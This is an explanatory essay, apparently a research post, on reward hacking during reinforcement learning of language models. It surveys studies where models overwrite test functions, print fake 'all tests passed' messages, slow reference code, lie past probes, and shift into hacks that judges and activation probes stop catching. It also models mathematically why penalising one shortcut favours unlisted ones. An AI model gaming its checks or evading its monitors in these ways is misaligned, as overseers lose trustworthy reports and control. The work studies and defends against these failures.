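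Zhong and colleagues automated the cycle with three language-model agents. A hacker tries to pass the checks without doing the task, a fixer changes the checks to reject that exploit, and a solver confirms that an honest solution still passes. The loop ends after ten rounds, or earlier if the hacker fails three times in a row. They tested the loop on KernelBench, where agents write fast code for graphics processors. In the simplest version, the hacker couldn't read the checks and the tasks didn't share fixes, and the loop classified the checks as robust by the second round. Stronger models then attacked them without any hints. Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded in 20% of its attempts and Claude Opus 4.7 in 61%, the same as its rate before the hardening.

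Three failures in a row are weak evidence of safety. Even if each attempt independently had a 20% chance of success, all three would fail about half the time, since $0.8^3 \approx 0.51$. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) describes a similar loop that stops when its budget runs out or when the hacker can't reach the target reward within its allotted attempts. Stopping for either reason doesn't prove that no route is left.

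The full version of the loop, in which the hacker could read the checks and the tasks shared their fixes, did much better. Both stronger models' success rates fell to 0% by the eighth round and stayed there, but the hacker in the loop was still finding new exploits when the run ended after 14 rounds.

KernelBench suits this method because its tasks all use the same checks, so a fix discovered on one task protects the rest. The surviving defenses for the matrix multiplication task all came from work on 13 other tasks. Terminal Bench is a more varied set of command-line tasks, and the same approach reduced Gemini 3.1 Pro's success there only from 39.2% to 16.7%. Zhong and colleagues also found tasks that no change to the checks can protect. One asks the agent to overwrite a file several times before deleting it, but from inside the container the result looks the same as an ordinary deletion.

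Repeated listing also tends to block honest work. On Terminal Bench, the share of honest attempts that passed fell from 76.1% to 65.2%. On KernelBench, the loop's unedited final checks rejected every attack but also every honest solution, because one defense had disabled the standard way of submitting code. The loop didn't detect this because the experimenters had replaced the solver with a fixed reference solution that didn't use this method. After they relaxed two defenses, honest solutions passed at least 92% of the time and attacks still failed.

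These results suggest that a list of exploits eventually stops needing new entries when the routes share a few steps and each entry blocks a shared step instead of one visible form of the exploit. KernelBench meets these conditions fairly well. A general-purpose container with a network connection and several accounts meets them about as poorly as Terminal Bench, or worse.

### Estimating the routes that nobody has seen

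A developer who has collected many exploits can estimate how much the list misses. The Good-Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, was designed for cases where some categories haven't yet appeared in a sample. Let $N$ be the number of successful probes and $n_1$ the number of routes that appeared exactly once. The estimated probability that the next exploit uses an unseen route is

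$$\hat{M} = \frac{n_1}{N}$$

For example, if 12 of 1,000 successful probes each used a route that no other probe used, about 1.2% of further exploits will use a route that isn't on the list.

The reasoning is easiest to follow by removing one probe from the record. If its route appears nowhere else, then it would have been a surprise to someone who had seen only the other 999. This is true of 12 of the 1,000 probes, so surprises make up 1.2% of the sample. More formally, let $p_i$ be the probability that a successful exploit uses route $i$. The expected values of the true unseen share and of the estimate are

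$$\sum_i p_i (1-p_i)^{N} \quad \text{and} \quad \sum_i p_i (1-p_i)^{N-1}$$

They are nearly equal because the routes that matter here are rare, so the extra factor $1-p_i$ is close to 1. The developer doesn't need to know how many routes exist, but the estimate depends on what counts as the same route. If the developer treats every cached copy of a fix as a separate route, more routes will appear only once and the estimate will rise. The estimate also doesn't measure severity, and a single unseen route could lead to admin rights.

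The most important assumption is that the trained policy samples routes in the same way as the prober. Zhong and colleagues give a reason to expect this to be roughly true. Models of the same generation learn from similar data and have similar abilities, so the prober is unlikely to miss a route that the policy would find. They think the loop suits training in which the policy and the prober are the same kind of model. This is plausible, but they didn't test it, and their simplest KernelBench run shows what can happen when the attacker is stronger than the prober.

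Training can also find rare routes that probing misses, because it makes many more attempts. If a route has a 1 in 10,000 chance of turning up in any attempt, a prober that makes 1,000 attempts has about a 10% chance of finding it. A training step with 25,000 rollouts has a 92% chance if the route is open in all of them. One exploit on KernelBench slowed down the reference program so that the agent's own code seemed fast. A hacker without access to the checks never found this trick in 49 attempts, but hackers that could read the checks succeeded with it twice. Zero successes in 49 attempts is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%.

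Training also changes how often the model uses each route. The prober's 1,000 successes show those frequencies before any penalty, when every route earned the same reward. Once the list takes effect, 98.8% of exploits at those frequencies are penalized, and the other 1.2%, which use unseen routes, still earn reward. The share of unseen routes will stay near 1.2% only if the updates don't favor the routes that still earn reward.

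## What gradient updates do when one of several shortcuts is penalized

Gradient updates favor behaviors that still earn reward. But a trained policy doesn't necessarily compare its options the way Yudkowsky's searching agent does, so how much a penalty on one shortcut pushes it toward another depends on how the updates shift probability between behaviors.

### A formula for how probability moves

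Suppose every rollout falls into one of a few options, such as honest work, shortcut A and shortcut B. Let $p_i$ be the probability of option $i$ and $r_i$ its average reward. The average reward over all options is $\bar r = \sum_j p_j r_j$. In the simplest model of training, each option grows or shrinks in proportion to its advantage:

$$\frac{dp_i}{dt} = p_i \,(r_i - \bar r)$$

Here $t$ stands for the amount of training, which is the number of updates times the step size. Dividing both sides by $p_i$ shows that $\ln p_i$ changes at the rate $r_i - \bar r$. Since $\bar r$ is the same for every option, the options differ only in the factor $e^{r_i t}$ that each one gains:

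$$p_i(t) = \frac{p_i(0)\,e^{r_i t}}{\sum_j p_j(0)\,e^{r_j t}}$$

Evolutionary game theorists call this the replicator equation. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) derives it for a policy that mixes several fixed behaviors and learns by the natural policy gradient, which measures the size of a step by how much the policy's probabilities change rather than its parameters. *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (Mei, Dai and colleagues, 2021) describes the natural policy gradient as the prototype for PPO, a widely used training algorithm.

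The ratio of shortcut B to honest work (H) follows directly:

$$\frac{p_B(t)}{p_H(t)} = \frac{p_B(0)}{p_H(0)}\, e^{(r_B - r_H)\,t}$$

The ratio of shortcut B's probability to that of honest work grows at a rate that doesn't depend on the probability or reward of shortcut A. Penalizing A lowers the average reward $\bar r$, which raises the advantages of B and of honest work by the same amount, so the ratio grows exactly as it would have without the penalty.

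### A worked example with two shortcuts

Suppose the untrained policy works honestly in 98.9% of rollouts, takes shortcut A in 1% and takes shortcut B in 0.1%. Honest work earns 0.35 on average, as in the bug-fix example, and both shortcuts always pass the tests and earn 1. A shortcut becomes as common as honest work when

$$t = \frac{\ln\big(p_H(0)/p_i(0)\big)}{r_i - r_H}$$

With no penalty, A reaches that point at $\ln(98.9)/0.65 \approx 7.1$. If the developer then adds A to the list of penalized behaviors, with a penalty of 1 point, A earns 0 and gradually disappears, and B reaches the same point at $\ln(989)/0.65 \approx 10.6$.

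| Training time $t$ | No penalty: honest / A / B | A penalized: honest / A / B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.9% / 1.0% / 0.1% | 98.9% / 1.0% / 0.1% |
| 5 | 77.7% / 20.3% / 2.0% | 97.3% / 0.2% / 2.5% |
| 10 | 11.9% / 80.1% / 8.0% | 59.8% / 0.0% / 40.2% |
| 15 | 0.5% / 90.4% / 9.0% | 5.5% / 0.0% / 94.5% |

With the list, the takeover takes 50% longer. A developer who stops training at $t = 5$ would see a policy that is honest 97% of the time and has almost stopped using the listed shortcut. By $t = 10$, 40% of rollouts use B, which isn't on the list. B also ends up far more common than it would have been without the list. Without it, both shortcuts earn a reward of 1 and grow at the same rate, so B can never exceed one eleventh of the total.

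A larger penalty would make A disappear faster but wouldn't change when B overtakes honest work. If B started at one in a million, it would overtake honest work at about 21, only twice as late. Raising the honest success rate to 0.90 instead would delay this more, to about 69. In that case the searching agent would still take the shortcut immediately, but a developer training a policy may well have stopped before B overtakes honest work.

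The formula also shows which shortcut comes out ahead. At time $t$, the most probable option is the one with the highest value of

$$r_i + \frac{\ln p_i(0)}{t}$$

Early in training, the second term dominates, so the policy favors what it already did most often. With enough training, only the reward matters, and the policy converges on the choice that Yudkowsky's agent would make. In the earlier bug-fix table, changing what the tests import scored 0.96 and using the service account scored 0.95. If the policy initially used the service account ten times as often, changing the import would become the more common choice only at $\ln(10)/0.01 \approx 230$. In practice, the nearest unblocked strategy for a trained policy is often the unlisted shortcut that it already tries most.

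### When rare behaviors learn slowly

The delay is different under the ordinary policy gradient. If the policy has one adjustable parameter for each option, that parameter changes at the rate $p_i(r_i - \bar r)$. Because of the extra factor $p_i$, the policy learns slowly about behaviors it rarely samples. Barzdukas and colleagues prove that the probability of every option below the maximum reward still eventually goes to zero. Between two options that share the maximum reward, the one that starts out more common keeps growing relative to the other.

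In a numerical solution of these equations for the example, A overtakes honest work at about time 80 without a penalty, and B overtakes it at about time 2,100 when A is penalized. The penalty multiplies the time until a shortcut overtakes honest work by about 27 under this rule, compared with 1.5 under the natural gradient. Only these ratios are comparable, because time is scaled differently under the two update rules. The ratio of B to honest work first falls by about a quarter here, because most of the probability that A loses goes to honest work, the option the policy samples most. B still overtakes honest work eventually, but a training run could easily end first.

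Neither rule matches the training of a real language model, which has billions of shared parameters and no separate entry for each shortcut. But some evidence suggests that reinforcement learning can act mainly by redistributing probability. Barzdukas and colleagues fine-tuned a small model on transcripts from two invented characters. Alice answers questions labeled A and refuses those labeled B, and Bob does the reverse. Afterwards the model responded as each character about half the time. They then rewarded correct answers to A questions only, and the model became Alice almost every time. Its accuracy on B questions fell from 40% to zero, although the questions were identical apart from the label. Because they built the model to behave as a mixture, the result shows that this kind of selection can happen, but not that ordinary models always learn this way.

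Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran a closer test of the worked example in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on examples that included some hacks, then trained it on the Countdown-Code puzzle. At the start of this second stage, 2.0% of its rollouts replaced the test with one that always passes, 1.6% removed the check that the solution uses each number only once, and 0.8% substituted an easier problem. They then penalized only the replaced test, using a program that caught every such case and no others.

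The replaced test disappeared, but the model removed the check on the numbers in about 26% of rollouts. The outcome was similar whatever the size of the penalty. The formula predicts this, including which hack took over, since that hack was the most common one without a penalty. It didn't take over completely, possibly because a model that removes the check still has to find an expression that reaches the target. Ward and colleagues point out that a developer who could detect only the replaced test might conclude that this policy doesn't hack at all.

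Ward and colleagues found the same pattern in a smaller model that answered simple questions, such as the color of a banana. The reward included a bonus for each of the words "actually", "exactly", "quite" and "indeed", and the penalty covered all of them except "indeed". The model learned to say "indeed" consistently. They set out to study settings where a penalty fails in this way, so their results don't show how often it happens elsewhere.

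### Routes that never come up

The formula gives every option some probability, and any option with a positive probability eventually grows if it earns enough reward. But a real training run has a limited number of rollouts, and the updates can only reinforce shortcuts that appear in them. If a shortcut has a one in a million chance of appearing in each rollout, a run of 51,200 rollouts has only about a 5% chance of producing it even once.

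Exploration therefore matters as much as reward. At a starting probability of 0.1%, B would appear about 51 times in that run even if its probability never grew, which gives more than enough examples for the updates to act on. The developer can reduce this number by removing a shortcut, which sets its probability to zero, or by making the task easier, which gives the agent less reason to look for one. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested five frontier models and found that hacking became more frequent as tasks got harder, in most models and environments.

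Training can also stop the policy from exploring. Mei and colleagues analyzed a simple problem with one decision, a fixed reward for each action, and updates based on sampled actions instead of exact averages. With the natural gradient, each sample of an action raises its parameter by a substantial amount. If the policy samples one mediocre action many times in a row, the probability of every other action shrinks exponentially, and there is a real chance that the policy never samples the best action again. They show that the ordinary gradient, which is less aggressive, converges to the best action.

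The difference comes down to whether a sum is finite. Suppose B starts at 0.1%, each step has eight rollouts, and updates toward honest work halve B's probability at every step. The expected number of times that B will ever appear is then

$$8 \times 0.001 \times \left(1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac14 + \dots\right) = 0.016$$

So B almost certainly never appears. If its probability instead shrinks in proportion to $1/t$, the sum grows without bound and B will eventually appear, though that may take an extremely long time.

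A list can therefore work by accident, if the model settles firmly on honest work before it samples an unlisted shortcut. GRPO makes this less likely, because the advantages in a group of eight honest attempts sum to zero, so the update doesn't favor honest work as a whole. Only groups that contain a penalized shortcut raise the probability of honest work relative to B.

The same lack of exploration can keep a model on a shortcut. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, trained models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on small grid games in which the visible reward differs from the designer's real objective. Training raised the visible reward but didn't improve the hidden score for that objective. They attribute this to the models' initial competence, which let them settle on a locally rewarding strategy before discovering the safe one. Neither prompts that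 encouraged exploration nor a bonus for more varied actions fixed the problem.

### When a penalty on one shortcut also affects another

The options in the formula share nothing except the requirement that their probabilities add up to 1. A neural network uses the same parameters for all of them. When an update makes the use of an admin credential less likely, it may also weaken whatever leads the model to search configuration files for passwords, and the service account may depend on the same search. To a first approximation, a penalized rollout of A changes the log-probability of B by

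$$\Delta \ln \pi_\theta(B) \approx \eta\, A_A \; \nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(A) \cdot \nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(B)$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $A_A$ is the negative advantage of the penalized rollout. If the two gradients point in similar directions, B becomes less likely too. If they are unrelated, nothing happens to B.

The effect lasts only while A keeps appearing. In the worked example, A's probability falls roughly as $e^{-0.35t}$ once the penalty applies, so about half of all penalized rollouts occur before $t = 2$. B doesn't overtake honest work until $t = 10.6$. Once A is gone, no rollouts train the policy to avoid similar behavior, but each successful use of B still reinforces B.

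Suppose the early penalties make B ten times rarer as a side effect. Its starting probability is then effectively 0.01%, and it overtakes honest work at about 14.2 instead of 10.6. To prevent B from overtaking honest work altogether, the side effect would have to make B so rare that no rollout ever samples it, or the penalty would have to teach something that keeps applying to B. Experiments are needed to determine how strongly avoidance of one shortcut carries over to others.

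### Turner's argument that reward is not the target

*Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) argues against treating trained agents as reward maximizers, because reward strengthens whatever computations produced it. If a robot gets reward for putting trash in a can, the updates strengthen its habits of recognizing trash and picking it up, but they don't automatically make it care about reward. Even if the robot later understands that a button delivers the reward, it has no trained tendency to press the button, because it was never rewarded after thinking about the button.

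Proofs that reinforcement learning finds the highest-reward policy usually assume that the agent tries everything. Turner thinks this assumption fails in the real world. Taking drugs on the other side of the world might be very rewarding, but a person who has never tried them doesn't feel compelled to travel there. An AI that tried every possible action would quickly destroy itself, so practical agents won't explore that way. He advises keeping the reward button away from an AI until it can understand the effects of pressing the button.

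A policy moves to the service account only if some rollouts already use the account and earn reward, not because it has worked out that the account is now the best remaining option. Under this view, a developer concerned about nearest unblocked strategies should worry most about the shortcuts that appear early in training.

Turner mainly argued against the idea that agents will value the reward signal itself, and an agent can edit the tests without valuing that signal. He also limited his argument to policy-gradient methods that have no model of their environment, and said he hadn't analyzed what changes when training starts from a pretrained language model. He suggests in a footnote that starting from one could be helpful. He expects updates to follow concepts the agent already has, so someone who runs from wolves and is then frightened by a bear may learn to run from large furry animals.

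### Planning within a rollout

According to *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question posted on an online forum, the writer gwern argued in a debate with Turner that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. Some algorithms plan explicitly by comparing the expected results of many possible moves before choosing one. A language model that reasons at length can do something similar within a single rollout, whatever algorithm trained it.

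In the bug-fix example, the agent might notice that its fix fails a test, read the test file, see that it imports a helper module, and check whether it can write to that module. These steps are common in honest debugging, and training has rewarded them thousands of times. Only the next step, changing what the helper returns, is new. The rollout as a whole may never have occurred in training, but it isn't very unlikely, because each step follows naturally from the one before. Exploration therefore limits the agent much less than Turner's argument suggests. The updates only need to reinforce a general way of getting past obstacles, which the agent can then apply to a route it has never sampled.

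Tests by Çağatan and Zhao on models they hadn't trained on their games offer some support. GPT-5-mini played a boat race in which the agent should complete laps but gets reward for stepping onto arrow tiles. It learned to step on and off one tile repeatedly, and continued even after noting in its reasoning that it had been oscillating. Without training on the game, it must have drawn on abilities it already had, and perhaps on habits that its developer's training had reinforced.

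Reasoning didn't always lead to the exploit. Qwen3-235B-Thinking, which reasons before acting, completed proper laps and scored far better on the hidden objective. The prompts also didn't state the goal of the game. When Çağatan and Zhao told a version of Qwen3 without extended reasoning to complete laps, its hidden score rose from about −9 to 22, so some apparent loophole-seeking may just be confusion about the task. In the persistent-memory experiments of *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, models that had hacked once in a series of games tended to do it again. Their weights weren't updated between games, so the repetition must have come from the context alone.

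Suppose A and B both come from a general habit of looking for a way around the tests, and the habit at first leads to A ten times out of eleven. Once A is penalized, the habit's average reward is $1/11 \approx 0.09$, less than the 0.35 from honest work, so the updates suppress the whole habit, including B. But if the agent learns to choose B in more than 35% of these attempts, the average reward exceeds that of honest work, and training strengthens the habit again. The developer would see shortcuts decline and then return as B.

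### From Rebound to Remedy: hacking that fades and returns

Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, observed a similar decline and return, though without a penalty. They trained two small models, Phi-4-mini (4 billion parameters) and Llama-3.2-3B, on medium and hard programming problems from LeetCode, a site with practice problems for job interviews. They chose models from late 2024, before developers routinely used this kind of reinforcement learning, so that any hacking would come from the experiment's training. A solution earned 0.5 for code that compiled and another 3 for passing all the tests. The models could overwrite the function that ran the tests, but the prompt never mentioned this. Each run had 200 steps of 256 rollouts.

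Both models went through three phases, in all five random seeds:

- In roughly the first 10 steps, many rollouts replaced the test function with new tests. Most failed because the model's own solution didn't pass them.
- From about step 10 to step 25, the models mostly wrote ordinary solutions. Few were correct.
- After about step 25, the models overwrote the test function again, now with a print statement announcing that all tests had passed. This soon dominated training.

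Wu and Tang call the later hacks qualitatively different, and their code samples partly support this. At step 5, Phi-4-mini wrote a solution for checking whether two strings differ by one edit and added tests with specific inputs and expected answers. One expected answer was wrong, so the program crashed and earned a reward of 0.5. At step 100, its test function checked nothing and printed a success message, and the rollout earned 3.5.

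The method changed, but both kinds of rollout overwrite the same function using the same access, so a rule against modifying the test function would have caught both. The early attempts may not have been hacks, since programmers often add a few tests to their code, and a model that does this out of habit looks the same in the data as one that tries to cheat and fails. If the early attempts weren't hacks, the hacking began around step 25 rather than returning after a decline.

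Wu and Tang suggest that the models learned something during the second phase about what counts as passing output, which made their later hacks more effective. The redistribution formula offers a simpler explanation. Tests that the model writes for itself earn little reward, honest solutions earn slightly more on average, and the print statement earns the maximum but is rare at the start. Honest solutions therefore replace the self-written tests first, while the print statement becomes more common until it dominates. This explanation doesn't require the models to learn anything about passing output in the second phase. Counting how often the print statement appeared in the first ten steps would help to decide between the two explanations.

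Wu and Tang's other experiments fit the formula well. On easy and medium problems, where honest work gets more reward, Phi-4-mini never began to hack successfully. Llama still did, but it also solved fewer of the problems. They also capped the number of correct solutions that could contribute to each update, at values from 50 down to 10. In both models, hacking took over sooner when the cap was lower.

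### Advantage Modification

To reduce the hacking, Wu and Tang looked for a pattern in the models' internal activations. They wrote 80 pairs of sentences, none involving code, in which one sentence describes a shortcut and the other doesn't. In one pair, a worker judged on closed support tickets either closes them without fixing anything or solves the underlying problem. Wu and Tang averaged the difference in activations between the two kinds of sentence to get a "shortcut direction", then scored each rollout by how far its activations point that way. The score separated hacking rollouts from others with an AUC of 97.0, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. Directions for deception and for awareness of being evaluated tracked the hacking less closely.

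Their method, Advantage Modification, uses this score to reduce the reward before GRPO computes the advantages. Let $z$ be the rollout's score relative to its group, in standard deviations. In the version that worked best, a rollout with $z > 0$ receives

$$r' = r\,\big(1 - \alpha\,\sigma(z)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which rises from 0.5 at $z = 0$ towards 1. Rollouts with a below-average score keep their full reward. A second version subtracts $\alpha z$ instead. Wu and Tang set $\alpha$ to 2 in both.

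The table gives the share of test problems on which each model hacked when it had access to the test function, and the share it solved honestly when it did not.

| Training method | Phi-4-mini: hacked / solved | Llama-3.2-3B: hacked / solved |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 99.9% / 1.2% | 78.9% / 1.9% |
| Removing the shortcut direction while generating | 72.3% / 6.1% | 53.4% / 3.0% |
| Advantage Modification, subtracting | 64.8% / 4.2% | 47.8% / 3.0% |
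| Penalty from a language-model judge | 31.6% / 8.1% | 23.6% / 4.3% |
| Advantage Modification, multiplying | 24.9% / 12.0% | 15.1% / 5.1% |

Models trained without access to the test function solved 15.2% and 6.8%, so the best version recovered most of the lost ability. It also reduced hacking in two newer models, from 79.0% to 18.1% in Qwen3-4B and from 75.2% to 16.0% in Qwen3-8B. Wu and Tang tried the judge only on the two original models, where its results were fairly close to those of the best version, even though they gave it only a general instruction to check whether the rollout exploited the evaluator.

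The result depends heavily on $\alpha$. With $\alpha = 1$, Phi-4-mini still hacked 84.0% of the time. A successful hack with $z = 1$ then earns $3.5 \times (1 - 0.73) \approx 0.94$, still more than the 0.5 for an honest attempt that compiles but fails. With $\alpha = 2$, the same hack earns about −1.6. The redistribution formula gives the same threshold, since a shortcut keeps growing as long as it earns more than the alternatives. Wu and Tang chose $\alpha$ using the Phi-4-mini results, so the other models' results are a fairer test.

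The comparison within each group may explain why some hacking remains. If every rollout in a group hacks, about half of them have a below-average shortcut score, so they keep the full 3.5 points and gain probability. The penalty no longer depends on a list of forbidden acts, but it still leaves some hacks unpenalized, and the updates will favor those.

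## Replacing the list with a detector that judges each attempt

A listed penalty covers only the acts that a developer thought to write down. A detector can cover more because it compares each rollout with a general description of cheating. The developer subtracts reward whenever the detector flags a rollout:

$$R' = R - \lambda D$$

Here $D$ is 1 if the detector flags the rollout and 0 if it doesn't, and $\lambda$ is again the size of the penalty. The detector is usually a judge or a probe. A judge is a separate language model that receives the rollout and instructions about what counts as cheating. A probe is a small classifier that works on the policy's internal activations, much like the shortcut score in Advantage Modification.

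The instructions can be quite general. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) defined reward hacking for their judge as manipulating the evaluation to appear successful instead of completing the task. Their instructions also described how the evaluator worked, but not its loophole. In the bug-fix example, a judge with instructions like these could flag the altered import or the service account even though neither is on the developer's list.

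Developers already use judges alongside lists. *IQuest-Q1* (2026), a report on training command-line agents, describes rules that block hacks the developers had seen before, then audits in which a language model applies a written rubric. The audit in *FrogNano* shows why a judge helps even when there is a list. Its deliberately broad rules flagged 546 of 2,499 attempts, and the judge confirmed only 31 as hacks. If every flag had triggered a penalty, 94% of the penalties would have fallen on honest work, such as ordinary debugging with version control.

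The grader in *MiMo-V2.6* compares all the rollouts in a group and can run its own tests. Xiaomi reported a hack rate below 2%, but that counts only the hacks this grader confirmed, so nobody knows how many it missed.

### When cheating still pays

Suppose the detector flags a hack with probability $q$. Let $R_u$ be the reward for a hack that it misses, $R_p$ the reward for a hack that it flags, and $R_h$ the expected reward for honest work. Hacking pays when

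$$(1-q)\,R_u + q\,R_p > R_h$$

Solving for $q$ gives the detection rate at which hacking and honest work earn the same:

$$q^* = \frac{R_u - R_h}{R_u - R_p}$$

In the bug-fix example, honest work earns an average reward of 0.35. A shortcut that passes the tests earns 1, or 0 if the detector flags it and the penalty is 1 point. The detector therefore has to flag more than 65% of shortcuts for honest work to earn more on average. With a 2-point penalty, a flagged shortcut earns −1 and the threshold falls to 32.5%.

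False alarms raise the threshold again. If the detector also flags honest work with probability $f$, honest work loses $f\lambda$ on average, and the penalty makes hacking unprofitable only if

$$(q - f)\,\lambda > R_u - R_h$$

A detector that flags everything has $q = f$, so it gives the policy no reason to prefer honest work, however large the penalty.

The detection rate also varies by shortcut. Suppose that 1% of the untrained policy's rollouts alter what the tests import and 0.1% recover the published fix. The detector flags 95% of the altered imports but only 40% of the recovered fixes, perhaps because the recovered code is a real repair. It catches 90% of all hacks, which is above the 65% threshold. But with a 1-point penalty, the altered import earns 0.05 on average and the recovered fix earns 0.60, which is more than honest work earns.

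Gradient updates favor whatever earns the most reward, so the altered import will disappear while the recovered fix spreads. Under the redistribution formula, the recovered fix overtakes honest work at $\ln(989)/0.25 \approx 27.6$, compared with 10.6 if the detector never flagged it. By then almost every hack is a recovered fix, so the detector's overall catch rate has fallen from 90% to about 40%, even though the detector has not changed.

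The recovered fix plays the same part here as an unlisted action does under a list, which is a detector with $q = 1$ for the acts on it and $q = 0$ for all others. But the detector flags the recovered fix some of the time, so a larger penalty can eliminate it. With a 2-point penalty, the recovered fix would earn 0.20 and die out. Eliminating a shortcut that the detector flags 10% of the time would take a penalty above 6.5 points, and no penalty works if $q$ is zero.

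Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, applied these payoffs to lying. Their labeling scheme gave 2 points to a lie that a probe missed, 1 point to the truth and −1 point to a lie that the probe caught. Under this scheme, lying scores higher on average than telling the truth if the probe catches fewer than a third of lies. With GRPO, however, the model mostly lied once the probe caught fewer than about 70% of lies. The model didn't receive these payoffs directly, because a second model had learned to predict reward from the labels, so one third is at best a minimum for the detection rate needed to keep the model honest.

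The model also lied less when it explored less. Training it on a fixed set of paired answers, rather than its own, kept the lying rate under 25% at realistic detection rates. GRPO produced honest models when the probe was accurate enough or when a separate penalty kept the model close to its starting point.

In an earlier experiment at OpenAI, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) penalized models for revealing plans to hack in their chains of thought. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* reports that this could remove the plan from the text without stopping the hacking.

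### Wong, Engels and Nanda's three environments

Wong and colleagues wanted to study detectors in settings where hacking appears without prompting or special fine-tuning. They trained the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B with GRPO and without a chain of thought. Each step used 256 rollouts, and they repeated every experiment with ten random seeds, which mainly change the order of the training data.

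| Environment | What earns reward | How the model hacks |
|---|---|---|
| Programming problems from LeetCode | 3 points for passing the tests, 0.5 for code that compiles | Replaces the function that runs the tests |
| Medical questions with a leading suggestion from the patient | 1 point for matching a physician's answer, 0.5 for a wrong answer that matches the patient's suggestion | Agrees with the patient's mistake |
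| One-paragraph biographies | Number of facts (counted double), share of facts that are true, quality of writing | Invents facts |

The coding environment has the same loophole and rewards as Wu and Tang's experiments. Wong and colleagues counted a run as hacking if hacks came to outnumber correct solutions, or if the share of correct solutions fell below half its starting level.

They first applied a 3-point penalty whenever a probe or a judge flagged an attempt. They had trained the probe on examples of deception unrelated to the coding problems, and the judge was Qwen3 235B, a much larger model. In most runs, the models still learned to hack. Models trained with the judge solved slightly more problems than before training, but far fewer than models trained without the loophole. Models trained with the probe solved slightly fewer than before training.

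### Random errors and learnable errors

To test whether the real detectors were just too inaccurate, Wong and colleagues simulated detectors by randomly flipping some of the rollouts' true labels, leaving 90%, 70% or 50% of them correct. The simulated detectors with 70% and 90% accuracy matched or beat the real ones at both suppressing hacks and preserving coding ability, even though the real ones had been about as accurate or better before training.

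Their reward calculation for the 90% detector follows the payoff condition. A missed hack earns 3.5 points and a flagged one 0.5, so hacking earns $0.1 \times 3.5 + 0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.8$ on average. The model solves about 35% of problems when hacking starts to spread, and the detector wrongly flags 10% of honest attempts, so an honest attempt earns more, averaging $0.35 \times 3 + 0.5 - 0.1 \times 3 = 1.25$.

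Applying the same calculation to the other detectors explains more of the results. For the real detectors, the calculation uses their measured rates on coding examples before training.

| Detector | Hacks flagged | Honest attempts flagged | Expected reward: hacking / honest work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 51% | 10% | 1.97 / 1.26 |
| Judge | 67% | 4% | 1.48 / 1.45 |
| Simulated, 70% accurate | 70% | 30% | 1.40 / 0.65 |
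| Simulated, 90% accurate | 90% | 10% | 0.80 / 1.25 |

Hacking still earned more reward on average than honest work under the probe, so the probe could have failed without the model evading it. Hacking also earns more under the simulated detector with 70% accuracy, so matching the real detectors doesn't mean the simulated one stopped the hacking. A detector with random errors needs an accuracy of about 83% for honest work to earn more, or about 66% if the penalty is twice as large.

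The judge's results are the best evidence that the kind of error matters. It started close to the threshold, in a much better position than the simulated detector with 70% accuracy, yet it did no better. Random errors affect every hack equally, so no variant earns more reward than another and training doesn't favor any of them. The judge's errors followed a pattern, and during training the hacks changed into forms that were harder for it to recognize. In the three runs that Wong and colleagues checked, its accuracy fell by 43%. Three other judges not used in training also became 30% to 34% less accurate on the same rollouts, so a second judge of the same kind may miss the same hacks.

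With the probe, the model first shifted toward hacks that the probe already missed, as the example with the recovered fix would predict. Its internal activations changed only after hacking had become common, which led the probe to give the same text a lower score. Ordinary reward penalties were enough to cause this.

Four judges performed similarly before training, but the more capable ones lost less accuracy during it. Models trained with GLM 5.1 as the judge ended up solving 19.4% of the problems, compared with 12.7% for those trained with Qwen3 235B. Letting the judge reason before answering helped Qwen3 235B but hurt GLM 5.1.

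### A probe trained on the environment's own hacks

Wong and colleagues also built a probe from hacks that the model had produced in the coding environment itself, during three runs without a detector. When they repeated those runs with the probe's penalty, the model didn't hack and its activations didn't shift. In seven more runs with the probe and new seeds, hacking stayed suppressed, but the activations shifted at least as much as with the original probe.

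The distinction matters if a developer wants to keep using the probe. In another run, a sensitive version of the original probe flagged about 60% of rollouts at the start, all of them false alarms, and the model never learned to hack. But its activations drifted throughout training, and the probe's catch rate on a fixed set of known hacks fell from 89% to 48%. Someone reading only the model's answers would have seen nothing wrong, even though the probe would have missed many hacks that appeared later.

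Letting a model hack in one training run and then repeating the run with identical data is too expensive for large-scale training. A training set that included easier problems also helped the in-domain probe.

The same three researchers had reported better results in *Steering RL Training*, a 2025 post based on three seeds, where a penalty based on a probe eliminated hacking. That probe had also learned from hacks on problems like those in the model's training, so the later failure of a probe trained on unrelated deception doesn't contradict this result.

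### How strong the signal should be

A developer can strengthen a detector's influence by raising the penalty, lowering the threshold for flagging a rollout, or making the penalty proportional to the detector's score. Wong and colleagues measured this influence as the average size of the penalty relative to the rest of the reward in the first 20 steps. Hacking was less common when the influence was greater (a correlation of −0.65). With probes, the activations also shifted more, but this link was weaker (a correlation of −0.24 with a score that falls as evasion grows).

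Penalties of half the correctness reward didn't work at all because hacking still earned more than honest work. A flagged hack earned $3.5 - 1.5 = 2.0$, compared with 1.55 for honest work, so even a perfect detector would have failed. With a proportional penalty of twice the correctness reward, the models in 40% of runs stopped solving problems and returned wrong answers that the probe scored as harmless.

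Another option is screening, which drops flagged rollouts from the update instead of penalizing them. With probes, this prevented the shift in activations, because a lower probe score no longer raised the reward. But hacks that the probe already missed still spread, and screening didn't help when judges did the flagging.

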